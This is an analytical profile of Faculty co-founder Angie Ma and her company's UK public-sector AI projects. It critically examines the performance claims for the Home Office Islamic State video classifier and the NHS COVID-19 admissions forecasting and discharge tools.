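# Angie Ma on AI in the UK public sector and Faculty's government work

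## Angie Ma, Faculty and her views on AI in government

Angie Ma is a physicist who co-founded Faculty, a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and public bodies. She started it in 2014 with Marc Warner, its chief executive, and Andy Brookes, its chief technology officer. The consulting group Accenture bought Faculty in March 2026. Ma argues that AI can greatly improve public services if people use it safely. Her examples are mostly Faculty's own work: a tool for the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, that detects Islamic State videos, and forecasting software for hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS).

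### From physics to a training scheme

Ma gave the fullest account of her career in an interview with Alejandro Cremades, host of the start-up podcast DealMakers. She lived in Beijing until she was about five, then in Hong Kong, and came to a British boarding school at 14. She meant to study electrical engineering but missed the grades and took physics instead. In the early 2000s she and some friends started a business that tuned databases for online shops. It found a few customers, but the founders fell out and the company "failed spectacularly", as she put it in TNW's *Sharing the AI journey* (2024). She then tried law, decided she would be bad at it, and went back to physics for a PhD at University College London (UCL).

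A year into her PhD, around 2007 by her reckoning, Ma joined a group discussing AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm. In Entrepreneur UK's *Tales from the Trenches* (2025), she credits the founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google later bought, with introducing her to AI. *Inspiring women*, a business profile from about 2017, describes her own research as nanotechnology work on optical detection for medical diagnosis. It also credits her with founding Data Science Lab, a community of more than 2,000 data scientists.

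By 2013 Ma had decided that academic research took too long to show results. Warner, then a research fellow in physics at Harvard, had come across an American boot camp that prepared academics for jobs in industry. Both wanted to leave academia, but Ma told Cremades that they were "pretty unemployable", as physicists in their early thirties who had never held an ordinary job. Britain had no such course, so they set one up, partly to attend it themselves, though they never did.

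The course was an eight-week fellowship for people with advanced degrees in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Each fellow received training and spent about six weeks on a data project at a host company, which could then offer them a job. The host paid a fixed fee, and the course was free for fellows. Ma described the attraction for employers as "try before you buy". In February 2024 she put the number of alumni at more than 500, while Faculty's page about itself, *Putting AI to work for the world*, gives over 425. The difference matters little here, but company figures like these are imprecise, and some in later sections matter much more.

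### How the fellowship became a government supplier

Host companies liked the fellows' projects and began asking for help with harder ones, according to Amazon, whose cloud computing arm supplies Faculty. The business, which first traded as Advanced Skills Initiative and then as ASI Data Science, became a consultancy as well as a school. By around 2017 it had completed about 150 projects, had clients such as easyJet and the BBC, and had raised £1.5 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype. By October 2019 it had taken the name Faculty and claimed more than 300 projects across 23 sectors and eight countries, according to O'Reilly's *Angie Ma* (2019), Ma's biography for a technology conference. At the conference, she was helping to teach a two-day course for managers on what AI can and cannot do.

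Ma was chief operating officer throughout those years and also served as chief people officer, the executive in charge of staffing. She had left both posts by February 2024.

Faculty worked for government as well as commercial clients. The Home Office announced the video tool in February 2018, when the company was still called ASI Data Science. The NHS brought Faculty into its pandemic response in 2020, and the Ministry of Defence also became a client. Faculty sold software too, first Sherlock ML, a platform for data scientists to build models, and later Frontier, a forecasting product.

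Investors valued Faculty more highly with each funding round. GMG Ventures, the venture capital arm of The Guardian's publisher, joined a 2019 round that reportedly valued the company at £80 million. In *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm*, Armitage (2020) put the GMG stake at £1.3 million and quoted a technology executive who thought government contracts were raising Faculty's value because governments are a reliable source of income. In May 2021, Faculty announced £30 million from the Apax Digital Fund, which took its total funding to nearly £40 million (Faculty, 2021).

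Accenture announced on 6 January 2026 that it would buy Faculty. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported that Faculty had about 400 staff and had worked closely with the government. Accenture completed the purchase on 16 March 2026. The companies did not disclose the price, though BusinessCloud reported that it was more than $1 billion. Warner stayed on as Faculty's chief executive and also became Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture (2026) did not mention Ma in its notice of completion. Faculty now lists her only as a co-founder and describes her executive roles in the past tense.

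As an example of what it had bought, Accenture cited the Early Warning System, software that Faculty built with the NHS to forecast COVID-19 admissions and bed needs. Ma uses the government projects as evidence that AI helps the public, but they also help make Faculty worth buying, so everyone who has owned a share of the company has had a reason to describe them generously.

### What Ma has said about AI

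In her most direct statement about government, Ma told Entrepreneur UK in March 2025 that AI "will play a huge part in improving public service delivery" and will make workers more productive. She said people must use it only in a "safe, connected and human-first way", but did not explain what "connected" meant. In the same interview, she called AI one of the few tools that could help Britain stay competitive.

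A year earlier, in her March 2024 interview with the technology news site TNW, she had defined "human-first" AI as "designed by humans, to augment human decision making, not to replace it". This definition is as much about how an organisation arranges its work as about its software, because the same forecast can inform a nurse's decision in one hospital and replace it in another.

The British technology news site UKTN interviewed Ma in January 2024. The headline of the article, *Faculty founder*, gives her position as "AI should be explainable and human-first". An editor wrote those words, so they are weaker evidence of her view than a quotation would be. They are consistent with her other statements, since people can hardly exercise judgement over a system whose outputs they cannot question.

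Ma also warned about hype in two podcasts in February 2024. In UKTN's *Why AI is a double-edged sword in an election year*, from 13 February, she said that businesses hurrying to adopt AI tools ran a "risk of getting caught up in the hype cycle". A week later, in DealMakers' *Angie Ma On Raising $60 Million To Build An AI Company* (2024), the interview with Cremades, she explained that AI had become the first topic of conversation in boardrooms, but leaders were unsure what to do with it. Many bought assorted tools for quick gains when, in her view, they should have made larger, strategic investments. She said the applications with the most effect were often "less sexy" than chatbots, and gave the example of software that predicts when patients in Welsh hospitals will be ready to go home.

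This is sensible advice, but it is also a sales pitch, because Faculty sells large custom projects. In the same answer she said that perhaps three in four executives believed their companies might go bust if they failed to expand their use of AI within five years. That sort of fear feeds the hype she was warning about. She was talking about companies throughout, and neither interviewer asked whether she thinks ministries are prone to the same mistake.

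With elections due across much of the world in 2024, Ma told UKTN that it was "right for the public and people to be concerned" about AI's part in democracy. She acknowledged the threat from deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people), but also saw an opportunity for AI to improve education in the democratic process.

These are only a handful of remarks, most of them from friendly settings. Cremades, who sells fundraising services to founders, introduced Faculty as "literally a rocket ship". Entrepreneur UK opened its piece by crediting Ma with a "quiet revolution". TNW interviewed her for an article on raising the profile of women who found companies, and The Independent's *Dr. Angie Ma on AI, leadership, and making the E2E 100 list* is an 82-second video about an award. HSBC's banking arm for start-ups sponsors the UKTN podcast, and HSBC is a Faculty client, though nothing suggests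 this shaped the questions. Amazon's undated page is part of a series promoting women founders who use its cloud services, and on it Ma thanks Amazon for making Faculty's growth possible.

These are interviews rather than policy papers, and no interviewer asks how Faculty arrived at its numbers. Entrepreneur UK and TNW both stated performance figures for Faculty's systems as fact, without a source. The interviews are good evidence of what Ma believes and which projects she is proud of, but weak evidence that the projects worked. Repetition across several outlets does not strengthen that evidence, because the information very likely came from the company each time.

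### The Vote Leave work

Faculty drew hostile coverage for its paid work during the 2016 referendum for Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The Canary, a left-wing news site, found five invoices from ASI to the campaign for work that included advertising. The invoices were in the database of the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending.

Criticism of Faculty grew as it won government contracts. The Guardian and its sister paper The Observer repeatedly questioned the company's closeness to the government and to Dominic Cummings, who had directed the Vote Leave campaign and later advised the prime minister. The papers' parent group held shares in Faculty at the time, which The Guardian disclosed at the foot of its articles. Faculty has always said that it won its contracts through open and proper procurement.

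Faculty said it stopped doing political work in 2019. When it raised money from Apax in 2021, Warner told the technology site TechCrunch that the company would "never again" work in politics, as Global Venturing reported. On the UKTN podcast in February 2024, Ma described the media attention as "distracting" Faculty from its core work.

Ma gives a business reason for the decision, saying that the coverage took up the company's time and distracted it. She does not say whether she thinks the work itself was wrong, or whether critics had a point about a firm working for a political campaign and then selling services to a government later run by that campaign's leaders. Her explanation fits a little awkwardly with her view, from the same episode, that the public is right to worry about AI and democracy. Faculty is one of the few British AI companies with first-hand experience of a national campaign,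 and a fuller account from her of what it did there would have been useful to people with that worry.

### Four tests for the government projects

Ma's conditions for good public-sector AI are measurable benefit, human judgement, explainability and safety. These are general, but specific enough to judge Faculty's own projects by.

Measurable benefit has the most support in her own statements. She told Amazon that Faculty's NHS work had "a tangible benefit", and she told Cremades that organisations should see a return on their investment in AI. When she talks about hospitals, she cites a percentage and a sum of money. But a percentage needs a comparison to show whether the tool caused the change. If a hospital frees beds in the months after it installs a forecasting tool, the tool may be responsible, or the hospital may have hired more discharge staff, or winter may have ended. The useful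 evidence is a count of what changed, compared with similar places without the tool or with the method it replaced, and preferably made by someone other than the seller or the buyer.

Ma's definition of "human-first" supplies the standard for human judgement. It requires that humans design the AI and that the AI support human decisions, not replace them. Almost any system meets the first requirement, so the second is the more useful test. Checking it means finding out who makes the decision, what that person sees besides the software's output, and how often they overrule it. If a reviewer approves every item the system flags, the system meets the definition only on paper.

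The evidence for Ma's view on explainability is UKTN's headline, so it would be unfair to hold her to a strict technical definition. In ordinary use, an AI system is explainable if people can find out why it produced a particular output. For example, a hospital manager needs to know which trends drove a forecast of admissions, while someone whose video a website has blocked needs a reason that they can contest. Secrecy can keep both from getting these explanations, even when the software is simple.

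Ma mentions safety more often than her other conditions but defines it less clearly. She told Cremades that organisations must reduce the risks of AI, but did not say which risks. In the research community she met as a student, "safety" often refers to the risk of losing control of very powerful systems. A hospital forecast or a video filter raises more ordinary questions that depend on the job: how often the system is wrong, who is harmed by its mistakes, what happens to the personal data it uses, and whether anyone independent checked these things before officials relied on it.

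## The Home Office tool for detecting Islamic State videos

On 13 February 2018 the Home Office announced new software to detect Islamic State propaganda videos. Faculty, then called ASI Data Science, had built it with £600,000 of public money. Amber Rudd, the home secretary, was travelling to Silicon Valley that day to meet the big internet companies, but the Home Office meant the software mainly for smaller sites that could not afford to build their own. *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, the Home Office's announcement, named the video site Vimeo, the publishing service Telegra.ph and the file-storage company pCloud as examples. The Home Office had counted more than 400 platforms used by Islamic State supporters in 2017, including 145 that were new in the second half of the year.

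The fullest account of the project is Faculty's *Home Office*, an undated chapter from the company's book of customer stories. It is marketing, but it includes details the government never gave. Tom Drew, head of data and innovation in the Home Office's counter-terrorism office, wanted to know whether machine learning could do his analysts' work fast enough to be useful. He approached ASI, which then had barely 20 employees. The work took more than nine months. Drew later joined Faculty.

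### How the tool differs from hash matching

Video sites could already block known propaganda with hash matching, in which software turns each known file into a short code, or hash, and blocks any upload with the same code. Faculty's *Arming small platforms with AI in the fight against terrorist propaganda* (2020) pointed out that people can alter a file so that it no longer matches, and that a new video has no hash until somebody finds it and adds it to the database. That delay is serious because Home Office research found that supporters shared a third of all links to a piece of propaganda within an hour of its release.

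ASI built a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell one kind of item from another, and trained it on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos so that it could recognise new ones. The classifier looked for typical images, symbols and songs, and for particular people. It also transcribed the speech and analysed the words. Drew thought the speech analysis would be the hardest part to evade, because the group could easily change its logo or music, but changing its message would defeat the purpose of the video. The classifier used only the video files, with no information about who had uploaded them.

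The tool was aimed at a narrow set of videos. John Gibson, who led the work at ASI, said in Channel 4 FactCheck's *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists* that the team had concentrated on "official, or quasi-official" videos from Islamic State's media agencies. These were slickly produced, and the Home Office considered them the most important. The tool might not cover homemade videos by individual supporters. Charlie Winter, a researcher on extremism at King's College London, noted in the Associated Press' *UK unveils new technology to fight extremist content online* (2018) that video of any kind made up only a small part of the group's output. He called the tool "a positive step" but not a solution.

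### What the 94% and 99.995% figures mean

The Home Office said the tool could detect "94% of Daesh propaganda with 99.995% accuracy". The first number is the true positive rate, meaning that the tool flags 94 of every 100 Islamic State videos.

The second number is easier to misread because "accuracy" here means the share of *other* videos that the tool correctly leaves alone, rather than the usual share of all items classified correctly. Faculty used the standard term for this, the true negative rate, in a later sales page, *Stay one step ahead of harmful and illegal content*. The remaining 0.005% is the false positive rate, or one wrong flag for every 20,000 ordinary videos. In its 2020 article, however, Faculty called the same number "99.995% precision", which is a far stronger claim because it would mean that only one *flag* in 20,000 was wrong.

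Neither rate means much without the other because, as the security writer Graham Cluley observed, anyone can write a program that catches every extremist video by flagging every video (Cluley, in *UK Government announces tool to detect and block extremist videos*). ASI said it could configure the software to catch 94%, which suggests an adjustable setting that trades missed videos against false alarms. According to Faculty, YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider such a tool feasible only if its false positive rate fell to 0.005%. ASI probably tuned the tool to that rate and then reported how much propaganda it still caught, which would explain why the reported false positive rate matches the target exactly.

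To see what a moderator would face, take a site with 5 million uploads a day. The tool would wrongly flag about 250 of them (5 million × 0.00005), almost regardless of how much propaganda there was. The number of correct flags depends entirely on how many Islamic State videos people upload:

| Islamic State videos per day | Correctly flagged | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
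| 1,000 | 940 | 60 | about 250 | about 79% |
| 100 | 94 | 6 | about 250 | about 27% |
| 10 | about 9 | fewer than 1 | about 250 | under 4% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The tool is equally good in all three rows, but a flag is probably right in the first row and almost certainly wrong in the last.

The bottom row may be closest to what a large site saw in 2018. Scientific American reported that the Counter Extremism Project, a group that monitors terrorist material, counted 1,348 Islamic State videos uploaded to YouTube between March and June that year. That is between 11 and 15 a day, out of about 5 million daily uploads by Faculty's figure. At those rates, only 4% or 5% of flags would have been correct. The group surely missed some videos, so the true share could have been higher.

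The tool can still be useful despite its low precision. A moderator can reasonably check about 260 videos to find a dozen pieces of propaganda, but nobody could find them by watching 5 million. A site that deleted every video the tool flagged, however, would mostly be deleting innocent ones.

The numbers look better for the small sites the Home Office had in mind. A site with 10,000 uploads a day would get about one false flag every two days. If Islamic State supporters posted ten videos there daily, about 95% of the flags would be right. The share of correct flags depends on the proportion of propaganda among the uploads, and supporters were targeting some small sites heavily.

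The government itself understated the review workload. Its announcement said that if the tool analysed a million random videos, only 50 would need human review. Those 50 are only the false alarms, and reviewers would also have to check the correct flags to tell which were which. The Home Office and ASI admitted the mistake to Channel 4 FactCheck, but the claim appeared again in March 2018 in the government's *National Security Capability Review*. Faculty made the same mistake in a 2022 case study for the technology trade association techUK, *Stopping the spread of online Daesh propaganda*, where it said that a site with 5 million daily uploads would have only around 250 videos to review.

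### How ASI tested it

To measure the false positive rate, ASI spent several weeks downloading the first few thousand videos uploaded to the internet each hour. Faculty says it needed a sample of "hundreds of thousands" of videos. This is a sensible way to estimate how often the tool would wrongly flag ordinary users' videos. But at a rate of one in 20,000, a sample of that size would contain only about 10 to 50 wrongly flagged videos, so the estimate is less precise than a figure like 99.995% makes it look. According to Faculty, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser vetted the procedure and was satisfied. The adviser worked for the customer, and no outside body appears to have tested the tool.

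Faculty does not explain how it arrived at the 94%. The figure's value depends mainly on whether ASI tested the classifier on videos it had kept out of the training set, preferably later ones, because the classifier's main advantage over hash matching was catching new releases.

A random sample also contains very few of the videos most likely to confuse the tool, such as news reports from Syria, which may include Islamic State's flags, songs and footage. ASI said it had tested the tool on examples chosen to trick it, and it published a demonstration in which the software distinguished an Al Jazeera report from an Islamic State video, as described in Middle East Eye's *Home Office-backed data scientists fighting IS online worked on projects with SCL*. But one successful example is little evidence of the tool's error rate. When FactCheck asked whether the tool flagged footage of the Syrian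 war more often than other videos, Gibson replied, "I don't know with confidence". He added that ASI had trained the model intensively to avoid this.

His uncertainty mattered to people like Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative website Bellingcat. YouTube's own software had wrongly deleted Higgins's videos about the Syrian conflict the year before. Neither ASI nor the Home Office gave a false positive rate for news and documentary footage, which would have been the useful figure for journalists and researchers.

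### The critics and the answer of human review

Neither the Home Office nor ASI published the test data, the method or the rules for labelling videos as propaganda. Withholding some of this was reasonable, since Islamic State could have used the details to evade the tool, but the secrecy made the claims very hard for anyone else to check.

Raheel Nawaz, who studied text and data mining at Manchester Metropolitan University, thought the labelling rules were the more important omission (Nawaz, in *Online Extremism*). Experts disagree about what should count as extremist, and a classifier learns the definition its trainers use. In Syria, for example, many armed groups resembled Islamic State, and some were aligned with it, without being part of it. Nawaz also objected that the tool covered only video and only one organisation, when text and far-right material could be just as dangerous. Faculty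 later addressed part of this objection by extending the model to al-Qaeda propaganda in video, audio, images and text. Nawaz welcomed the plan to have people make the final decision, since a wrong label could get someone's post blocked or, at worst, get them arrested.

The technology blog Techdirt was more hostile. Its article *UK's New 'Extremist Content' Filter Will Probably Just End Up Clogged* argued that false alarms would far outnumber correct flags on large sites and that people whose videos were removed would have no way to appeal. Jim Killock, director of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group, said that a small company might find it too complicated to review its own mistakes. He wanted the government to review them instead, with an independent appeals process.

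ASI's reply on false alarms was that a person would check every flag before anything was removed, which fits Ma's condition that AI should support human decisions. This is a good answer for a company with trained moderators, but a much weaker one for the sites that were supposed to use the tool. Faculty wrote in 2020 that many of them had no moderation team and that some were one-person start-ups. The arithmetic above shows that the number of flags would be manageable, but judging them would be harder. Higgins said that telling some Syrian videos apart takes people who understand the situation on the ground. The owner of a file-sharing site who gets an alarming flag from a government-backed tool will probably just delete the video, and even a competent first review does not give the uploader an appeal.

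The Cabinet Office, which coordinates government policy, had an ethics questionnaire for data projects. In *Home Office's ISIS AI project*, the privacy group medConfidential filled it in using only the government's public statements and press coverage. To the question of how officials will minimise risks to privacy, the group answered with Rudd's remark that "we need to stop this sort of material getting onto the internet". For the question about who signed the project off, it used the press release's line about Rudd welcoming the new technology.

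This shows how little the government had explained in public, though officials may have completed a proper assessment in private. Faculty later gave some of the missing answers, saying that the tool used no personal data about uploaders and that the chief scientific adviser had looked at the testing. The Home Office could have said both in February 2018 without helping Islamic State.

### Ma's claim about the tech giants

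Ma described the project to Entrepreneur UK in March 2025: "Tech giants said it couldn't be done. But Faculty proved otherwise". She said the company had developed AI that "could detect and remove extremist content within two hours".

A senior official supports the first part. Matthew Collins ran Prevent, the government's programme to stop people becoming terrorists, when ASI built the tool, and later became a deputy national security adviser. In Faculty's techUK case study, he said that technology leaders around the world "had said this wasn't possible". Elsewhere, he recalled that the companies were still relying on manual checks and that the government "had to prove to them that machine learning could help". Collins was in a position to know, but he was Faculty's customer and the case study is promotional material.

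Neither he nor Ma names a company that said automatic detection was impossible. The closest thing in Faculty's account is a February 2017 remark by Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that even if reviewers got 99% of decisions right, there would still be millions of errors over time. He was right to warn about scale, but he did not say that automatic detection was impossible.

By the time of the launch, the big companies were using automated detection. The Home Office acknowledged in its announcement that many of them had developed technology for their own platforms. Facebook said the same day that its automated systems found 99% of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda material it removed, as quoted in Protothema's *UK outs extremism blocking tool and could force tech firms to use*. That figure excludes material Facebook failed to find, but it does show that the company used automated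 detection heavily. So Ma's claim may fairly describe private conversations in early 2017, but it is misleading about the industry in 2018.

Faculty's case study goes further and says that all the major video platforms adopted their own AI models "following the launch" of its tool, but some had done so before the launch. Marc Warner made a more modest claim in *AI for counterterrorism* (Warner, 2018), the summary of an October 2018 talk. He credited the Home Office with encouraging the large platforms to invest in detection and presented ASI's tool as help for the small ones. The government's pressure may well have worked. Collins made nine trips to the American west coast in two and a half years, and he says the companies' engineers became much more engaged once he could show them a working model.

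### Where "two hours" came from

The two-hour figure started as a finding about how supporters share links. Home Office research showed that they spread most links to a new piece of propaganda within two hours of its release. (Faculty now puts this at more than 90%, while the Home Office said only "the majority".)

At the United Nations in September 2017, the prime minister, Theresa May, said that links to Islamic State propaganda were staying up for 36 hours on average, down from six days. She wanted companies to find and remove new material "within one to two hours" (May, in *PM speech at UNGA*). She spoke almost five months before the tool's announcement, and Silicon Republic reported in February 2018 that the algorithm was still incomplete. Faculty's chapter, however, places the speech in 2018 and says that May knew from ASI's results that her demand was possible.

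In March 2018 the government connected the target to the tool for the first time, writing in the National Security Capability Review that the tool could "screen" all of Islamic State's video propaganda "within our two hour benchmark for removal". This claim about processing speed is believable, because the software takes about as long to analyse a video as the video takes to play. But screening a video only means checking it, and by the government's own figures the tool would miss 6% of the propaganda it checked.

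Ma says the tool detects and removes the content within two hours, but the software could not remove a video by itself. A site had to install it, someone had to review the flag, and the site had to take the video down. Nobody has published removal times for a site that used the tool. The Counter Extremism Project found that 76% of the Islamic State videos it tracked on YouTube in 2018 were gone within two hours, but YouTube had its own detection systems. Ma could accurately say that Faculty built software fast enough to help a site meet a two-hour target.

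### Who used it

Faculty says the Home Office made the tool free to "a host of" smaller platforms, and the company wrote in 2020 that it was proud to keep offering its models at no cost. But neither Faculty nor the Home Office names a platform that installed the tool, and no platform, including the three in the original announcement, appears to have said publicly that it did.

In 2022 Faculty described a different use for the tool. The company wrote in its techUK case study that the model had "mainly been deployed by law enforcement to detect and analyse terrorist content online", and that British police were using it to inform their counter-terrorism strategy. Faculty's later sales page is also aimed at government agencies. Police analysis of propaganda that is already online may well be valuable, but it is not what Rudd announced. The Home Office had promised to stop most of it from getting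 online. A false positive on a video site may get someone's post removed, while one in a police system could draw an innocent person into an investigation, which was Nawaz's worst case. Faculty gives no error rates or results for the police work.

Faculty's *Memes and Daesh propaganda* (2020) described a shift in propaganda from official productions to quick, disposable material made by supporters. Gibson had said the original tool might not cover this kind of material, and the 94% figure does not measure how well any tool handles it. Faculty had found that it could build models for this material too. It said they would need to be explainable and would require more human scrutiny, because supporters' posts are often harmful but legal.

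In April 2025 the Home Office began a study of file-sharing sites with the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, a body that Facebook, Microsoft, YouTube and Twitter set up in 2017. Only the forum's members can read the full report, but two of the forum's staff summarised the findings in August 2026 (Mellea and G. (2026), in *GIFCT Partners with UK Home Office on File Sharing Report*). Islamist terrorists still regularly use these sites, and they post the same material on several at once so that some copies survive. The material stays available despite hash matching, user reports and rules against it. The recommendations include sharing more hashes, web addresses and file names between companies. The summary does not mention Faculty's classifier.

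Mellea and G. report that terrorists' choice of file-sharing service does not appear to depend on weak moderation. This complicates the reasoning behind the 2018 project, since the Home Office had assumed that Islamic State was drawn to small platforms partly because they lacked the resources to detect its videos. Terrorists seem to prefer services that they already know and that offer anonymous uploads and end-to-end encryption. A free classifier would be little help on encrypted services, because the company cannot open its users' videos to analyse them.

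## Hospital forecasts and patient data in the pandemic

Faculty's pandemic work for the NHS had two main parts. One was the NHS COVID-19 Data Store, a database that NHS England set up in March 2020 to bring together information about patients, tests, beds and equipment. Faculty was one of several contractors on the Data Store, which was the subject of the dispute over patient privacy. The other was the Early Warning System (EWS), software that Faculty built with the NHS to forecast COVID-19 admissions. The claims about saving lives concern the EWS.

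### Faculty's part in the Data Store

The Data Store ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Within it, the American data company Palantir managed its Foundry platform and built dashboards for officials, according to NHS England's *NHS COVID-19 Data Store*. Faculty and the consultancies McKinsey and Deloitte supplied analysts.

In a witness statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Warner (2023) said that Faculty had just started a contract to support the NHS's AI Lab when he offered more help because of the virus on 3 March 2020. Senior officials were then getting their figures from printed slides, which soon went out of date. He recalled that the slides at one point showed infections doubling every six or seven days, when the data pointed to two or three. Over a fortnight, infections would multiply by four or five at the slower rate and by at least 25 at the faster one.

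Much of the early work was collecting data, cleaning it and establishing what the numbers meant. If a patient enters intensive care at 11 pm, a hospital could count them that day or the next. Either choice is reasonable, but anyone comparing hospitals needs to know which one each hospital made. Warner says officials invited him to meetings because Faculty had seen all these choices. He attended two with the prime minister, both at Dominic Cummings's request.

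### How the EWS made its forecasts

Faculty outlined its method in *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study for its trade association, techUK. The software used each trust's recent COVID-19 admissions, positive tests, calls to the NHS's 111 helpline, and data from Apple and Google on people's movements. Tests and calls are useful because people usually take a test or ring for advice before they are ill enough to need a hospital.

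Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, cite research in which cases predicted admissions only four to seven days ahead. To forecast three weeks ahead, as the EWS did, a model must also predict infections that have not happened yet.

Faculty fed these inputs into a Bayesian hierarchical model. A Bayesian model starts with an expectation and adjusts it as evidence arrives. Faculty's model is hierarchical in that it groups trusts by region, and the trend among a trust's neighbours shapes the expectation for that trust. This helps because a single trust may admit only a few COVID-19 patients a day, so a rise from four to six could be chance.

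Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a trust's few admissions suggest growth of 30% a week, while admissions across its region are growing by 10%. If the model gives the trust's own data a weight of one quarter, it forecasts growth of 15%:

0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%

In the simplest model of this kind, the weight is D ÷ (D + N), where D is the variance in true growth rates among the region's trusts and N is the variance that chance adds to this trust's own estimate. A weight of one quarter means N is three times D. A large trust with many admissions has less noisy figures, so it might get a weight of three quarters and a forecast of 25%. Faculty does not appear to have published the EWS's equations, and the real model also weighted the tests, calls and movement data.

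*Real-time COVID-19 hospital admissions forecasting with leading indicators and ensemble methods* (Mellor, Christie and colleagues, 2023) describes a UK Health Security Agency model that shares information in a similar way. It combines a trend for each trust with a trend for its region and an adjustment for the day of the week. Fitting each trust separately gave very uncertain forecasts. Extending a trend also fails when an epidemic changes direction, so the researchers added models that used 111 contacts and Google searches about symptoms. Combining several models gave better forecasts over three weeks than the individual models gave over two. These results suggest that Faculty's general approach was sound and that three-week forecasts for single trusts were feasible, although the model was not the EWS itself.

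The EWS updated its forecasts daily for trusts, regions and the whole of England. Users could see how much each input had influenced a forecast, how earlier forecasts had compared with real admissions, and how reliable the forecast ranges had been. Warner told the Inquiry that the reasons behind a forecast matter because infections spreading in the community may call for a local lockdown, while infections spreading inside a hospital call for better hygiene.

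A display of inputs is not enough to settle that question. It can show that local test results pushed a forecast up, but a manager still has to work out why more people are testing positive. Even so, this is a good example of the explainable AI that Ma asks for, and people still made the decisions. Warner called the forecasts one of many pieces of information that NHS directors used when moving patients between hospitals or sending out ventilators.

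### How well it worked

Faculty said in 2022 that around 1,000 people across the NHS were using the EWS or its outputs. Faculty's *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic* gives the figure as "over 1,000 daily users". The company also puts the number of predictions at over half a million, whereas Warner told the Inquiry there were "millions". Both counts could be right if Faculty and Warner were counting different things, since one three-week forecast contains 21 daily numbers, but neither count is evidence that the predictions were accurate.

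Two senior NHS officials praised the software. Keith Willett, who directed NHS England's response to COVID-19, said it let his team review likely problems one to two weeks ahead and plan for them with local leaders. Ming Tang, the chief data and analytics officer, called it "incredibly important" for helping local teams bring back other services safely. Both were well placed to know whether the forecasts were useful, and Willett's account is specific enough to take seriously. But they gave these quotes for Faculty's own case study, and Tang had helped to lead the programme she was praising.

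In March 2022 the EWS won a Health Service Journal award for the best healthcare analytics project. Warner told the Inquiry that it had won awards for its impact on NHS decisions, but the journal's deputy editor said that the judges chose winners "primarily on the innovativeness and commitment to healthcare" (Faculty, 2022). In the same announcement, a Faculty director credited the EWS with "saving thousands of lives". Faculty gives no calculation for this. An estimate would need to account for what NHS managers would have done without the EWS, using other forecasts and their own local knowledge.

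Faculty's main public figure for accuracy is that the EWS was 112% "better at predicting admissions compared to a simpler model". Faculty does not give the measure, the simpler model, the period, or how far ahead the forecasts looked. The figure cannot mean 112% less error, because even a perfect forecast has only 100% less. It may mean that the simpler model's error was 2.12 times as large, in which case the EWS cut the error by about 53% (1 − 1/2.12). It may also mean that some accuracy score rose by 112%, which is hard to interpret without knowing the score. The choice of simpler model matters a lot, since one that assumes admissions will stay the same is easy to beat when they are climbing steadily.

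Meakin and colleagues published all these details for their own forecasts of daily admissions, which they made on 30 dates between October 2020 and April 2021 for up to 129 English trusts. One model projected past admissions forward, another used local cases from several days earlier, and a third spread local cases over the usual delay before admission. They also averaged the three. For their baseline, they assumed that admissions would stay at the latest level. They scored forecasts worse for giving wide ranges and for missing the true number.

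The average of the three models made 29% less error than the baseline at seven days and 24% less at 14 days. But its 90% ranges were too narrow, and at 14 days they contained the true number only 76% of the time. The third model was the best individual model at seven days, but at 14 days it did worse than assuming no change.

The study did not include the EWS, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Faculty's figure. A 53% cut in error would be about twice the improvement Meakin and colleagues achieved. This is possible because the EWS used helpline and movement data that they did not, but Faculty may also have chosen an easier baseline or period.

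No independent evaluation of the EWS appears to be public, and Warner's evidence to the Inquiry is a supplier's account. He said some EWS forecasts went to SPI-M, a group of modellers advising the government, which he thought had combined them with many others. Combining them was probably a good idea, since averaged forecasts did well in the published studies, but it makes the EWS's own contribution hard to isolate. The NHS could presumably still do a proper evaluation, since the software displayed old forecasts alongside the real figures.

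The NHS later returned to Faculty, and its data scientists worked with the company on a tool that forecasts admissions through accident and emergency (A&E) departments three weeks ahead, according to NHS England's *AI tool improving outcomes for patients by forecasting A&E admissions*. What appears to be the same tool is now available to every English trust and has about 170 active users a month, according to Government Transformation's *AI demand forecasting tool deployed across NHS emergency departments*. The NHS's return to Faculty is some evidence that the EWS was useful, but not of how accurate it was.

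### Ma's claim about bed-blocking

Ma told Amazon that Faculty had deployed AI that "improved patient discharge rates and addressed the bed-blocking crisis". Bed-blocking happens when patients who are well enough to leave stay in hospital, often because the care they need elsewhere is not ready. The EWS forecast admissions and bed needs, and Faculty does not mention faster discharges in its own accounts of it. Most readers would assume that the EWS achieved the improvements Ma describes, because she mentions them straight after describing the system.

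Ma was probably thinking of another Faculty product, Frontier, which uses a hospital patient's age, medical conditions and previous stays to predict how long they will need to stay, so that social care services can prepare. In December 2022 Hywel Dda University Health Board, which runs NHS services in west Wales, was testing it at four hospitals, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI cure for bed blocking can predict hospital stay*, a summary of a Times article. This fits the Welsh example Ma gave on DealMakers. Faculty also worked on bed allocation at Kettering General Hospital, but NHS England's *Improving hospital bed allocation using AI* describes shorter stays only as a potential benefit.

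The first figures for the Welsh tool were projections. In *Frontier Discharge Management* (2022), Faculty estimated that the tool could save Hywel Dda 3,000 bed days and £1.4 million a year, and make room for 850 more planned patients. Its later sales page, *Frontier for the NHS*, lists capacity for more than 850 extra patients among the results that an unnamed NHS partner "has achieved". If this is the same 850, Faculty has presented an estimate as a result. The page also displays the Health Service Journal award, which the EWS won, so Faculty's marketing blurs the distinction between the two products, much as Ma did in her interview.

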